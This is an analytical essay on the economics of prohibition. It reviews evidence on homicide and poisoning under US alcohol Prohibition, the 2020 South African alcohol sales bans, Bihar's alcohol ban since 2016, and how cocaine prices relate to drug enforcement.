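But the series covers different states in different years. The United States had no national crime figures before 1930, so the early numbers come from death certificates, which the Census Bureau collected only from states in its death registration area. That area had ten states in 1900 and covered the whole country by 1933. A draft of *Are underground markets really more violent?* (Owens 2009) shows that the states that joined just before Prohibition had particularly high murder rates. Suppose the registered states have 50 million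 people and 5 murders per 100,000. If a region of 10 million people with 17 murders per 100,000 joins them, the recorded national rate rises to 7, even though the murder rate hasn't changed in either place.

In 1995 Douglas Eckberg estimated the rates for the missing states. According to Owens, almost all of the recorded rise between 1900 and 1933 came from adding new states to the records, along with some undercounting before 1907, and Eckberg's corrected series shows no dramatic crime wave. Dills, Miron and Summers (2010) use the same series in *What Do Economists Know about Crime?* and describe a persistent increase over the first three decades of the century and then an enormous fall in the 1930s. The increase they describe began about twenty years before national Prohibition. The fall in the 1930s fits the theory better, but repeal coincided with the Depression and a pause in urban growth.

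The year 1920 is also a poor dividing line, because thirty-two states had adopted their own bans by then. Thornton reports that the homicide rate in large cities averaged 5.6 per 100,000 in the first decade of the century, 8.4 in the second and 10 in the 1920s. Almost two-thirds of the increase came before the 1920s. He attributes this earlier part to state bans, wartime restrictions and the federal narcotics law of 1914. State bans can't explain much of it, though, because about two-thirds of the 64 large cities whose ban dates Livingston lists in *Murder and the Black Market*, including New York, Chicago and Philadelphia, had no ban until the national one.

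### Enforcement spending and homicide

Miron (1999), in *Violence and the U.S. Prohibition of Drugs and Alcohol*, compared the national homicide rate with the enforcement of alcohol and drug prohibition over most of the twentieth century. The rate was higher when enforcement was stricter, even after he accounted for the age of the population, imprisonment, the economy, gun availability and the death penalty. He concluded that prohibition had substantially raised the homicide rate.

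Miron's study uses only one observation a year for one country, so anything else that rose and fell with enforcement could account for the result. Owens notes that Miron measured enforcement by federal spending and used the uncorrected homicide figures. His period also includes the drug war of the 1980s and 1990s, so the result isn't an estimate for alcohol Prohibition alone.

In a later review, *Drug Prohibition and Violence*, Miron explains why he thinks violence depends more on enforcement than on the ban itself. A weakly enforced ban leaves many legal or nearly legal sources open. During Prohibition these included medicines, sacramental wine, industrial alcohol and small amounts of homemade alcohol. Stricter enforcement closes these sources and pushes more trade into the black market. It also makes that market more violent, because arrests break up agreements between rival sellers and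 remove suppliers buyers trust. Miron accepts that state bans before 1920 brought nothing like the homicide rates of recent decades.

### Comparing states

State bans began in different years, and a few states stayed dry after 1933. Owens used these differences to compare murder rates from 1900 to 1936. In the raw data, bans are associated with a 41% higher murder rate. Comparing each state only with itself at other times roughly halves the difference. Adjusting for urbanization reduces it to 8%, and adjusting for education, immigration, race, age and national changes from year to year reduces it to below 1%. The published article, Owens (2011), also concludes that murder rates did not rise on average when states outlawed the alcohol trade.

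The final estimate has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way, so it is compatible with a moderate rise or fall. It is also weak evidence about national Prohibition. The 1920 ban applied to every state at once, so a model that adjusts for national changes in each year can't separate the ban's effect from everything else that happened in the 1920s. The estimate therefore depends on the states' own laws, which were often weaker. Only thirteen of the thirty-two states banned imports as well as production and sale. Without the year-by-year adjustment, Owens finds about 7% more murders under a ban, a result at the edge of statistical significance.

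Her adjustment for urban growth may also remove too much. In her model, an increase of three percentage points in the urban share of a state's population is associated with 16.5% more murders, which is a lot to attribute to city life alone. She also estimated the urban share between censuses by assuming it changed at a constant rate, so the variable may partly capture other gradual changes, including the spread of the illegal liquor trade.

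Doctors sometimes recorded murders as accidents or suicides, so Owens repeated the analysis with all gun deaths, suicides and all deaths from external causes. None of these increased under a ban once she adjusted for population changes.

One finding in Owens (2011) does support the theory of violent black markets. Dry states had more homicides where the "wet" side was more popular, which is where one would expect more people to keep buying alcohol illegally.

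In *The American Temperance Movement and Market-Based Violence*, Owens (2014) looked at the ages of homicide victims. In modern crime data, when drug policy increases violence between dealers but reduces violence by intoxicated people, murder rates rise for people in their twenties relative to older and younger people. Owens found that the spread of alcohol bans had a similar effect on the age pattern of homicides in state data from 1900 to 1940. This is good evidence that bans changed the kind of killing that took place, but it doesn't show whether the total rose or fell.

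### Comparing cities

Livingston studied 64 of the 68 largest American cities from 1911 to 1929. Cities are better to study than states because most of them did not choose when to go dry. Only two of the 64 voted for a ban in the 1910s, and state or national law forced it on the others, so a local rise in murder is less likely to have caused the ban. Many counties had also gone dry before their states did, so a state's murder rate may already have included some black-market violence when its ban began.

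A simple comparison in Livingston's data shows 2.0 to 3.5 fewer murders per 100,000 people under a ban, against an average of 9. The smaller figure, from cities with complete records, is not statistically significant. Livingston suspects the comparison mainly reflects a temporary drop in the first dry year, before bootleggers had organised.

He then used arrests for drunkenness to estimate the size of each city's alcohol market. These records cover only 1914–1925 and fewer than fifty cities. One extra arrest per 100 residents went with 1.7 more murders per 100,000 under full prohibition, compared with 1.1 when alcohol was legal. By these figures, a ban reduces murder only if it cuts drunkenness arrests by more than a third:

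1 − 113/169 ≈ 33%

Trends differed widely between cities. Between 1914 and 1925, Chicago's drunkenness arrests rose from 2,226 to 3,055 per 100,000 people, and its murder rate rose from 10 to 15.1. In Boston, arrests fell from 8,432 to 4,962, and the murder rate fell from 3.8 to 3.3.

Whether the average city passed the one-third threshold depends on which estimate of arrests is used. Dills, Jacobson and Miron's estimates of the ban's own effect are below the threshold even in the first three years, which would imply somewhat more murders, but the unadjusted fall in arrests after 1923 is above it, which would imply fewer.

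The threshold may be too high. Livingston notes that drinkers probably moved from saloons to private homes, where police were less likely to see them. If so, each arrest under the ban represented more drinking than an arrest before it, and murders per arrest would have risen even if drinking had become no more dangerous.

The largest estimate comes from South Carolina, which outlawed private liquor sales in 1893 and gave the state a monopoly. Bodenhorn (2016), in *Blind Tigers and Red-Tape Cocktails*, compared counties that the change affected to different degrees and found that homicide rose by 30 to 60% in some of them. Residents could still buy legal liquor, but state shops offered less choice at monopoly prices, and black markets developed alongside them. The study shows that restrictions short of a ban can cause serious violence, but a figure for some counties in one southern state in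 the 1890s is a poor guide to the national effect of Prohibition.

### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement arises because the studies measure different things. Miron estimates the effect of stricter enforcement, Owens estimates the effect of a state ban, and Livingston estimates the number of murders for a given amount of drunkenness. Owens's result for state laws does not rule out Miron's, because a ban might raise the murder rate only when it is strictly enforced.

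The total also combines two opposite effects. Suppose a state has 100 murders a year, 40 of them because somebody is drunk. A ban that cuts drunken killings by 30% prevents 12 murders. If bootleggers then kill 12 people, the total stays at 100, but more of the victims are young men in the liquor trade. Owens argued in LSE's *Evidence from prohibition shows that legalizing marijuana and ending the black market* (2014) that something like this happened, and that a fall in drunken killings essentially offset any extra black-market ones. Her findings on victims' ages support this, although nobody has counted the two kinds of killing nationally. In Chicago, where police records allow a rough division, a 2009 study that Owens summarises found that much of the change in murder came from killings the police did not connect with alcohol.

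The evidence therefore supports the claim that the illegal liquor trade was more violent than the legal one, but not that Prohibition caused the whole national rise in murder. State bans probably had a small net effect on murder, and the net effect of the national ban remains uncertain because no part of the country was exempt from it.

### Poison in industrial alcohol

Factories need alcohol for solvents, antifreeze and many other products. From 1906 the federal government exempted this alcohol from the liquor tax if manufacturers made it undrinkable, a process called denaturing. A common additive was wood alcohol, or methanol, which can blind or kill. It is hard to remove because its boiling point is close to that of drinking alcohol.

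Denaturing mainly protected tax revenue until 1920, when Prohibition gave people a much stronger reason to drink industrial alcohol. Bootleggers bought or stole it, tried to remove the poison, and sold the result as gin or whiskey, but some removed too little. Officials knew that people were drinking it, and at the start of 1927 the Treasury doubled the amount of wood alcohol in a common formula to discourage them. Bootleggers' customers never saw the poison label that denatured alcohol carried when it left the factory.

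The usual death figures for poisoned liquor are 1,064 in 1920 and 4,154 in 1925, which Thornton takes from the writer Thomas Coffey. They are probably too high, because they look like totals for all deaths from alcoholism. The death rate from alcoholism in 1920 was 1.0 per 100,000, which in a population of about 106 million gives 1,060 deaths, almost exactly Coffey's number. His figure for 1925 is about 3.6 per 100,000, slightly below the average alcoholism death rate of 3.9 for 1926–1929. If Coffey did use these totals, they include people who died from drinking unpoisoned liquor, and part of the fourfold increase reflects the recovery in drinking. The true number of poisonings could be well below Coffey's figure, but it can't be calculated from it, because doctors may also have recorded some poisonings under other causes.

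Many of the deaths from denatured alcohol resulted from the ban and the denaturing rule together. Denatured alcohol killed far fewer people when safe liquor was legal to buy. Bootleggers' mistakes would also have been less deadly if the government had kept the ban but required additives that tasted foul and did little harm. The ban alone created other dangers. According to Thornton, large numbers of amateurs made moonshine without following any production standards, and they often made liquor that could injure or kill.

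The National Commission on Law Observance and Enforcement observed that the wealthy could generally get pure liquor, while poorer drinkers risked poisoning (quoted in Levine and Reinarman).

### Jamaica ginger

The worst single episode involved Jamaica ginger, or "jake", a patent medicine that shops sold openly. It contained well over 50% alcohol, and poor drinkers bought it as a cheap substitute for liquor. Federal rules required enough ginger in it to make it unpleasant to drink. Inspectors could test the ginger content by boiling off the liquid and weighing the residue, so some manufacturers replaced part of the ginger with cheaper, milder substances that left a similar residue.

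In early 1930 a Boston firm used tri-ortho-cresyl phosphate, an industrial chemical that makes plastics and lacquers more flexible. It had little taste and passed the test, but it damaged nerves in the spinal cord and limbs. Nobody made a complete count, but tens of thousands of people lost some or all of the use of their legs, and many never fully recovered.

Manufacturers added this poison to try to cheat an inspection, not because the government had ordered it. That can happen in a legal market too, but Prohibition had turned a stomach remedy into a popular drink, and the rule meant to stop people drinking it gave manufacturers a reason to disguise what was in the bottle. Because jake came from registered firms through ordinary shops, victims could trace the source more easily than if they had bought from an illegal dealer.

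### From beer to spirits and back

Thornton argues that Prohibition also made alcohol more dangerous by making it stronger, which he presents as an example of the iron law. In the price quotations he takes from Fisher, beer rose by more than 700% and spirits by 270%. The price of beer relative to spirits therefore more than doubled, as the iron law predicts.

Drinking changed in the same direction. The table uses figures from Levine and Reinarman, whose beer and wine estimates for 1925 and 1930 come from Warburton. Consumption is in gallons of pure alcohol per person aged 15 or over.

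| Year | Beer | Spirits | Wine | Spirits as a share of all alcohol |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1915 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 33% |
| 1925 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 64% |
| 1930 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 60% |
| 1935 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 47% |
| 1940 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 38% |
| 1945 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 35% |

The share of alcohol consumed as spirits rose from a third to almost two-thirds, mostly because beer drinking collapsed. Americans drank 0.9 gallons of spirits per person in 1910 and about the same in 1925 and 1930. The average drink became stronger, but that doesn't mean the average drinker consumed more spirits. Thornton claims that virtually all production under Prohibition was of spirits and fortified wines, which can't be right if beer still supplied about a quarter of the alcohol in 1930.

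Wine does not fit the argument about bulk, because it is far bulkier than whiskey, yet people drank more of it. The likely reason is that the law tolerated some home winemaking, one of the exceptions Miron describes, so households did not have to smuggle wine.

Beer's share of all alcohol rose slightly between 1925 and 1930, from 21% to 27%. Under the iron law, the shift towards spirits should have continued as federal enforcement spending grew during the 1920s. The shares are rounded estimates of an illegal trade, so the small rise may not be real, but there is no sign of a further move towards spirits.

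Thornton's claims about the strength of individual drinks are less well supported. He writes that most estimates put the potency of Prohibition-era products at 150% or more of the normal level, which would make a 5% beer at least 7.5%. He also quotes Fisher, who had heard that bootleg liquor made people as drunk as ten times the amount of pre-Prohibition liquor. Higher alcohol content can't explain that, because even pure alcohol is only about two and a half times as strong as a 40% whiskey. Either other poisons produced most of the effect or Fisher's informant was exaggerating.

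Repeal provides a better test, because the need to hide alcohol largely disappeared. Beer supplied as much alcohol as spirits by 1935 and about 50% more by 1945, while spirits drinking fell below its Prohibition level. Beer's early recovery may partly reflect its legalization eight months before spirits and the Depression, when people had little money for expensive drinks. But beer had also overtaken spirits in the decades before Prohibition, and it did so again once brewers could operate openly.

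## Alcohol bans in South Africa in 2020 and in Bihar since 2016

Two recent alcohol bans are far better documented than Prohibition. South Africa stopped alcohol sales for several weeks at a time during the COVID-19 pandemic. Bihar, an Indian state of more than 100 million people, banned alcohol in April 2016 and has kept the ban. South Africa's July 2020 ban probably saved several hundred lives in five weeks. Bihar's ban may have reduced husbands' violence against their wives, but smuggling has become an organised business there, recorded crime has risen and bootleg liquor has repeatedly killed people.

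### South Africa's sales bans

The South African government banned the sale and transport of alcohol four times between March 2020 and July 2021, for 161 days in total, according to *Did COVID-19-Related Alcohol Sales Restrictions Reduce Alcohol Consumption?*. The government wanted to keep hospital beds free for COVID-19 patients by preventing injuries caused by drinking.

South Africa's longest ban began on March 27, 2020, together with a strict lockdown. *South Africa's COVID-19 Alcohol Sales Ban* (Matzopoulos, Walls and colleagues, 2020) reported a dramatic fall in violence and injuries. Some of this fall would have happened without the ban, because people who have to stay at home crash fewer cars and get into fewer bar fights.

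The July ban is much easier to study because most other pandemic rules stayed the same from June 1 to August 17, which makes it a good natural experiment. On June 1 the government let shops sell alcohol again from Monday to Thursday. After reports of a rapid rise in alcohol-related injuries, it announced on the evening of Sunday, July 12 that all sales would stop the next morning. Sales resumed on August 18.

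### Deaths from injury

*Alcohol, Violence and Injury-Induced Mortality* (Barron, Parry and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the July ban cut deaths from injury by at least 14%. An earlier version, *Alcohol and Short-Run Mortality* (Barron, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2021), explains the method. It uses national records of daily deaths from January 2017 to mid-September 2020 and counts those from unnatural causes, which include road crashes, violence and suicide but not illness.

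These causes killed 129 people a day in the six weeks before the ban and 106 a day during it. In 2017–2019 deaths barely changed between the same two periods, so the season doesn't explain the difference. Barron and colleagues also adjusted for weekends and for the days around the end of the month, when many workers are paid and deaths rise sharply. They estimate that the ban prevented about 21 deaths a day, or 740 over its 36 days. The 14% is those 21 deaths as a share of the 146 a day in the same weeks of 2019.

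They call this a lower bound on the harm that alcohol does. Sales were already limited before the ban, many drinkers had lost income during the lockdown, and some kept buying illegally. But the margin of error is wide, from 7 to 34 deaths a day, or roughly 5 to 23%, so the effect of the ban itself could have been well below 14%.

Nearly all of the fall was among men, and about half was among men aged 15 to 34. South Africa also had an unusually large amount of alcohol-related harm to prevent. Only 31% of people aged 15 or over drink, but they drink more per day than drinkers in all but five other countries.

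*Unexpected alcohol prohibition* (2022), a blog post about a later version of the study, reports that police figures also fell during the ban, by 21% for homicides, 33% for assaults and 19% for reported rapes, compared with the five weeks before it. There were at least 77 fewer homicides a week, or 11 a day, so prevented homicides may account for about half of the lives saved.

The government introduced a curfew from 9 pm to 4 am on the same day as the ban. Barron and colleagues argue that the curfew made little difference, because people already needed a valid reason to leave home. When the government shortened the curfew by an hour on July 31, deaths did not change. Deaths rose sharply when alcohol sales resumed in August, although the curfew stayed in force. However, the government relaxed other restrictions at the same time, so the August rise is weaker evidence of the ban's effect.

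An alcohol industry group paid for a study that, according to Medical Brief, found that the ban did little to reduce admissions to trauma units and suggested that curfews could have contributed to the decline. But the demographer Tom Moultrie and his co-authors found that full alcohol bans had more effect than curfews, according to Spotlight's *Alcohol bans had greater impact than curfews, study finds* (2021).

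Moultrie cited research at Tygerberg Hospital, where trauma admissions to intensive care fell by roughly half under the strict lockdown. But by his account, the hospital's researchers found that admissions were no different from 2018 under the looser rules of mid-2020, whether or not alcohol sales were allowed. This does not fit well with the July ban having had a large effect, though one intensive-care unit is a small sample compared with a national record of deaths.

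### Illegal sales, home brewing and cigarettes

Barron and colleagues cite press reports that people broke the bans, including one from May 2020 about a large boost to criminal gangs. They also cite research showing that many South Africans know how to make alcohol at home. Deaths from bad homemade liquor should count as unnatural, so the estimate of 21 lives saved a day already accounts for them, unless doctors wrongly attributed some of them to illness.

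The March ban came with little warning, which limited stockpiling, as *Alcohol and Tobacco Use in a Tuberculosis Treatment Cohort* points out. The July ban came overnight, but drinkers had already lived through one ban and could have spent the previous six weeks stocking up for another.

Five weeks of data are too few to establish whether the July ban became less effective as it went on. In the later version of the study, most of the fall in deaths came in the first few weeks, which could mean that drinkers then found other supplies. But in the 2021 version, Barron and colleagues found no significant effect when they compared only the ban's first two weeks with the two weeks before it. They suggest that drinkers were still using up their stocks, or that the comparison was skewed because only the two weeks before the ban included a payday weekend.

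South Africa's ban on cigarettes shows that illegal supply can develop within months. It lasted from March 27 to August 17, 2020, and many smokers still bought cigarettes, though at highly inflated prices, according to *When Cigarette Sales Suddenly Become Illegal*. Small manufacturers already sold through street vendors and informal shops before the ban, and the multinationals had long accused them of evading tax, which they denied. Sellers could use this existing network instead of spending years building one. Cigarettes are also easier to hide than beer because they are much less bulky.

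### Bihar's law and the smuggling trade

Bihar's government banned country liquor (cheap local spirits) on April 1, 2016, and all other alcohol four days later. Unlike US Prohibition, the ban covers drinking itself. Raj (2026), in *A Decade Of Prohibition In Bihar*, describes an October 2016 act that set minimum prison terms of ten years and allowed searches without warrants and collective punishment of families and villages. In 2018 the state reduced the penalty for a first-time drinker to a fine of 50,000 rupees or three months in prison, and in 2022 it cut the fine to between 2,000 and 5,000 rupees. Repeat offenders face a year in jail.

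Officials made 1,718,058 arrests in the first ten years of Bihar's ban, about 470 a day, according to Rediff's *Bihar Liquor Ban* (2026). The courts had dealt with only half of the 1.14 million cases by March 2026, and 99% of the completed cases ended in punishment. Drinkers made up 65% of the 56,904 people arrested between January and May 2026, according to police figures in The Pioneer's *Bihar liquor seizures rise 11% in first 5 months of 2026* (2026). A judge complained that investigators brought fewer cases against the leaders of liquor cartels than against poor people caught drinking, according to ORF's *Bihar prohibition an unmitigated disaster*.

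Much of the illegal liquor comes from outside the state. Bihar has long borders with Nepal and with three Indian states where alcohol is legal. In February 2026, a legislator complained that dozens of liquor shops had opened just across the border in Uttar Pradesh (Raj, *10 Lakh FIRs, 16 Lakh Arrests And Seizure Of 4.5 Crore Litres*, 2026). The government has set up 66 border checkpoints, but a senior police officer told Raj that only a small part of the illegal liquor is seized. Some police have joined the trade, including three officers whom excise officials caught in 2023 selling about 900 litres of liquor from their own station.

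The state also gave up its alcohol taxes. In 2016 the chief minister put the loss at 50 billion rupees a year. Finance officials now put it at around 500 billion, partly because they suspect that drinking is still widespread. That seems too high, because the loss would have had to grow 26% a year for a decade.

### Drinking, violence against women and crime

Drinking in Bihar since the ban is hard to measure, because people who tell a surveyor they drink are admitting to a crime. Suppose 15% of men drank before the ban and 12% still do, but a third of those who still drink deny it. A survey would show a fall from 15% to 8%, more than twice the real fall. Comparing Bihar with neighbouring states does not remove this error, because drinkers there have no legal reason to lie.

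Mukherji and Chakraborty (2025), in *Intoxicant Consumption Dynamics under Alcohol Prohibition*, use monthly household spending to compare Bihar with other states, and households that drank with households that did not. Comparing households within a state helps to separate the ban's effects from those of economic changes that affected everyone there. But families can leave illegal purchases out of a spending survey too, and if demand is inelastic, higher prices can raise spending even when people drink less.

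Surveys of violence against women avoid part of this problem, because a wife can describe her husband's violence without admitting to an offence of her own. Gulaty, in *The Impact of Closed Bars Behind Closed Doors*, used a survey of adolescents and young adults to compare places where drinking had been more and less common before the ban. Physical abuse rose after the ban, but the rise was 2.33 points smaller for every 10 percentage points by which drinking had been more common. The difference was largest among the poorest households.

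This suggests that the ban reduced harmful drinking. But Gulaty compares places by how much people drank before the ban, and other differences between heavy-drinking and light-drinking places could explain part of the result. The result also doesn't show that abuse fell overall. In Salon's *Bihar, India banned alcohol nine years ago* (2025), one interviewee said that women could not claim the ban had ended domestic abuse.

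Dar and Sahay (2018), in *Designing Policy in Weak States*, found that the ban increased crime in Bihar, even after they adjusted for offences against the liquor law itself. Violent and property crime rose most in districts where country liquor had higher black-market prices. Dar and Sahay's explanation is that police numbers are limited, so officers looking for liquor have less time for other crimes. By Raj's figures, police registered 577,000 liquor cases in ten years, and at one point 15 judges of the Patna High Court were hearing prohibition cases.

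The link with prices supports this explanation if liquor was most expensive where police enforced the ban hardest. But high prices also give sellers more to fight over and leave heavy drinkers with less money, so violence and theft could have risen in those districts even if police had kept up their other work. Dar and Sahay found the opposite of what happened in South Africa, where violent crime fell under a ban that lasted only five weeks.

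Some people may also have switched to other drugs. A Bihar minister conceded in February 2026 that children's use of paint thinners and drugs had increased somewhat. He gave no figures, and the increase may have had other causes.

### Methanol deaths in Bihar

Official statistics record 360 deaths from poisonous liquor in the ban's first ten years. According to ETV Bharat's Malayalam report *ബിഹാറിൽ വ്യാജമദ്യ ദുരന്തം* (2026), the opposition leader Tejashwi Yadav puts the number above 1,300. He has a political incentive to overstate the deaths, and the government has one to understate them.

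Families also have a reason to hide the cause. When bootleg liquor killed at least 26 people in Saran district in December 2022, a local medical officer said some households had not reported sick relatives because they feared the law, according to India Today NE's *Bihar hooch tragedy*. Victims of methanol poisoning need treatment quickly, so punishing drinkers can make the poisoning more deadly as well as make its victims harder to count.

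In April 2026, methanol killed 11 people in East Champaran district, in the third suspected mass poisoning of the year. Police found 1,263 litres of spirit in jars labelled as hydraulic oil, according to Hindustan Times' *Methyl alcohol caused death of 11 people in East Champaran* (2026). Police suspect smugglers brought it in from Uttar Pradesh as an industrial solvent, much as American bootleggers diverted industrial alcohol in the 1920s.

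A resident told ETV Bharat that tea stalls sold the drink for 50 to 60 rupees a litre (*Bihar Hooch Tragedy*, 2026). Police valued the liquor they seized in early 2026 at about 800 rupees a litre. They may overvalue what they seize, but the gap is so large that the poorest drinkers could probably afford little except the most dangerous product.

The cause of death is less certain in other cases. At least five people died in Saran in March 2026, and officials had not confirmed the cause when ETV Bharat published *At Least Five Dead, Several Ill In Bihar's Saran* (2026). After four people died near Patna in August, the state's prohibition minister argued that they had died too quickly for ordinary bootleg liquor to be the cause, and that somebody may have poisoned a bottle of a commercial brand, according to The Pioneer's *Patna hooch deaths may have been caused by IMFL* (2026). Bihar's police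 chief said that the state had no major poisoning in 2025, according to NDTV's *Over 36 Lakh Litres Of Liquor Seized In Dry State Bihar* (2026).

These totals don't show how many deaths the ban caused, because methanol also kills people in Indian states where alcohol is legal. Even Yadav's figure comes to about 130 deaths a year in a state of more than 100 million people. A small fall in drunken crashes and fights could have saved more lives than that.

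### Whether the length of a ban explains the difference

A short ban may work better than a long one because illegal suppliers have less time to organise. For this reason, Barron and colleagues warn against using their estimate to predict the effect of a long ban, during which illegal and homemade alcohol might replace legal purchases. Bihar's smuggling trade and the partial recovery of American drinking during the 1920s both fit this explanation.

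But South Africa and Bihar differ in too many other ways for a comparison to test it. During the July ban, South Africa had largely closed its borders and prohibited most travel between provinces, which would have hindered smugglers however long the ban lasted. Bihar's smugglers could buy legal liquor a short drive away. South African drinkers could also expect the shops to reopen, so some may have waited, and few people had reason to invest in a lasting illegal business. The South African studies mainly measure deaths, while the Bihar studies measure recorded crime and reports of abuse.

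Bihar's suppliers didn't need many years to set up either. By May 2017, thirteen months into the ban, large amounts of seized liquor had gone missing from police storerooms in Patna district, and senior officers blamed rats. Bihar's experience and South Africa's cigarette trade suggest that the time suppliers need depends heavily on whether they already have sellers, a legal source nearby and officials willing to help.

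A better test would track one measure of drinking or harm in one place from the first weeks of a ban into its later years. Bihar's seizures can't serve as that measure because they depend on police effort as well as the size of the trade. They were 11% higher in the first five months of 2026 than in the same months of 2025, an increase police attribute to stricter enforcement.

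## Cocaine and heroin in the United States and along the supply route

Federal law has restricted cocaine and heroin in the United States since 1914, and economists can track the purity-adjusted price of cocaine from 1981, a far longer record than the alcohol bans in South Africa and Bihar provide. Illegality has made both drugs much more expensive than they would be in a legal market. Yet prices fell while the country imprisoned many more dealers. When cocaine became scarcer along the supply route, killings in Mexico increased.

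### What the price of cocaine paid for

Caulkins and Reuter divided the retail price of cocaine in 1990 into the costs that it covered.

| Cost | Share of the retail price |
| --- | --- |
| Wholesale price in Colombia | 1% |
| Importing | 12% |
| Retail labour | 13% |
| Higher-level labour | about 3% |
| Seized drugs and assets | 8–11% |
| Money laundering | 2–4% |
| Packaging, processing and storage | about 2% |
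| Compensation for the risk of prison | 24% |
| Compensation for physical risk | 33% |

Growing coca and refining it into cocaine cost almost nothing. Nearly all of the cost of importing it was also compensation for risk. FedEx would carry a kilogram of a legal good from Bogotá to Miami for less than $50, but a kilogram of cocaine that cost under $1,500 in Colombia sold for around $15,000 in Miami. Caulkins and Reuter don't regard the difference of about $13,500 as monopoly profit, because smugglers compete with one another.

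The labour figure comes from a study of street dealers in Washington, who sold a median of $3,600 of drugs a month. They spent 66 hours a month selling and could have earned $7 an hour legally, so their time was worth $462, or 13% of sales. The estimate for physical risk, the largest item, also comes from Washington in the late 1980s, when the market was near its peak and had attracted many violent young men. That estimate may be too high for other cities and later years.

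Most of the markup on cocaine is added close to the user. Caulkins and Reuter cite a 2009 study in which a kilogram of pure cocaine cost $800 at the farm, $2,400 at export, $19,000 in Los Angeles, $27,000 when sold by the ounce and $122,000 on the street. The last step accounts for almost four-fifths of the final price, because a street dealer spreads his risk over so little cocaine. For example, a smuggler who wanted $5 million a year for his risks and handled 500 kilograms would need $10 a gram, while a street dealer who wanted $50,000 and sold half a kilogram a year would need $100 a gram.

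### Miron's lower estimates

Miron argued in *The Effect of Drug Prohibition on Drug Prices* (2003) that the gap between farm and street prices exaggerates how much a ban raises prices, because legal goods also get more expensive on the way to the customer. A gram of pure cocaine sold in the United States for 262 times the price of the coca leaf in it, and heroin for 844 times the price of the opium. The ratio was about 3 for ground coffee, 126 to 148 for an espresso and 556 for beer in a bar. If legal drugs had the same markup as ground coffee, black-market cocaine would cost 80 times its legal price and heroin hundreds of times. If they had the same markup as espresso, cocaine would cost about twice its legal price and heroin about six times.

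Miron thinks the espresso comparison is plausible, but it seems to understate how much the ban raises the price of cocaine. A café pays roughly the same rent and wages for each cup whatever the beans cost, so the ratio of an espresso's price to the cost of its beans is high mainly because one cup uses so few beans. If the ban doubled the price of cocaine, legal cocaine would sell for about $60 a gram. Exporters were selling it for under $1.50 a gram despite the ban, and legal freight would add five cents, so taxes and shop costs would have to make up nearly all the rest.

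His second method compares illegal drugs with the same drugs sold legally for medicine and research. One company charged $49 a gram for 100 grams of legal cocaine, while illegal dealers charged $34 a gram for the same amount. But the United States had only one legal manufacturer of bulk cocaine, and the Drug Enforcement Administration had found that European prices were 13 to 22% of the American price. Miron therefore divided the legal price by 5.7, which gives about $9 a gram. By that estimate, black-market cocaine was four times as expensive as legal cocaine.

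This is better evidence than the price of coffee, although 100 grams is a wholesale quantity. In the same data, one gram of black-market cocaine cost $107. A pharmacy would also charge more per gram for small amounts, but probably not three times as much, so the multiple for an ordinary user could be well above four.

The heroin estimate involves more guesswork. Miron started with the price of research-grade heroin, $4,680 a gram. He divided it by 10.9, the largest ratio he found between the prices of research-grade and prescription morphine, and then by the monopoly markup for cocaine. That gives about $75 a gram, one-nineteenth of the street price for similar quantities.

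Miron also explains why prohibition might raise prices less than people expect. Illegal sellers avoid taxes, safety rules, advertising and other expenses that, by his estimate, roughly double the price of legal goods. Enforcement multiplies costs by two or three, mainly through higher wages and seized drugs, so the two effects nearly cancel. But this calculation leaves out bribes and the inefficiency of working in secret, and he accepts that the full effect is larger.

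He concludes that cocaine costs 2–4 times what it would if legal, and heroin 6–19 times. Earlier research put the multiples at 10–40 for cocaine and in the hundreds for heroin. His low end for cocaine depends on the espresso comparison and is probably too low. Still, he is right that a legal market would have taxes and regulation, and even by his figures prohibition has a large effect on prices.

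Illegality does not always raise prices. A draft paper by Reuter and Caulkins, *Purity, price and production*, cites a study in which illegal bookmakers charged about the same as legal ones.

### A trade without machines

Drug dealers work by hand to avoid owning equipment that police could find. They also keep only small stocks where they sell, so they run out easily, and they have to guard against robbers and watch for police. A Chicago gang's accounts from the mid-1990s suggest that its average street dealer made about two sales a day.

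Testing the drugs accurately requires a mass spectrometer, which is expensive and could expose whoever buys it, according to Reuter and Caulkins. Wholesale buyers often have somebody snort a sample instead.

These methods raise the price but don't stop the trade, because selling drugs takes little capital and few specialised skills. Even high-level domestic dealers mostly buy drugs and resell them with almost no processing.

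Cocaine and heroin are compact enough to smuggle easily, as the iron law of prohibition predicts. People often attribute the shift from opium to heroin in Pakistan and Thailand to stricter bans. The law also implies that smugglers should ship heroin as pure as possible, particularly since corrupt officials and pilots charge by total weight. Yet in Turkey, average purity never rose much above 50% between 1999 and 2003, even in seizures of more than 10 kilograms. Reuter and Caulkins call this a puzzle. A ban may therefore favour a compact drug without making each shipment purer.

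### Why prices fell as prisons filled

Cocaine cost American users about $450 per pure gram in 1981 and less than $200 by 1994, according to Prieger and Kulick. Federal spending on drug enforcement rose almost sevenfold between 1981 and 1998. Caulkins and Reuter judge that a cocaine seller's risk of prison was probably more than five times as high in 2005 as in 1985, while the price was a quarter as high. If sellers demand more pay for more risk, the price should have risen.

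One possible answer is that the number of sellers grew faster than the number of prisoners, reducing the risk to each seller. This may have happened in the early 1980s, but between 1988 and 2000 the estimated number of frequent cocaine and heroin users fell by about a third while the number of prisoners kept rising. The estimates come from weak data, but Caulkins and Reuter think they are good enough to rule out the possibility that the market grew faster than enforcement in those years.

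Another answer, that dealers are easy to replace, explains why arrests did not empty the market but not why the price fell. About a million Americans sold cocaine at retail each year, or about 3,300 in a metropolitan area of a million people. A large police crackdown might catch a few hundred. The others could sell more, and people leaving prison with a criminal record often had few alternatives to dealing. But replacement dealers also risked prison, and they should have wanted to be paid for that risk.

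Perhaps dealers misjudged the risk. Suppose a dealer has a 50% chance of a prison term that he would serve only for $500,000. In theory he needs an extra $250,000 to stay in the trade. Half of the dealers who accept that sum never go to prison, and the rest serve the term for half of what they would have demanded. New recruits may give too much weight to those who avoid prison. An ordinary firm that underestimates its costs eventually runs out of money, but a drug business can look profitable until the arrest. Higher penalties may therefore take years to affect prices.

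Less violence could also have reduced prices, because dealers would have needed less compensation for physical danger. Dealers probably became older and calmer, judging by their customers' ages. The share of people entering cocaine treatment who were under 30 fell from 40% in 1992 to 26% in 2006. But prices fell by three-quarters, and eliminating the danger would have cut them by only a third, because compensation for it made up a third of the 1990 price.

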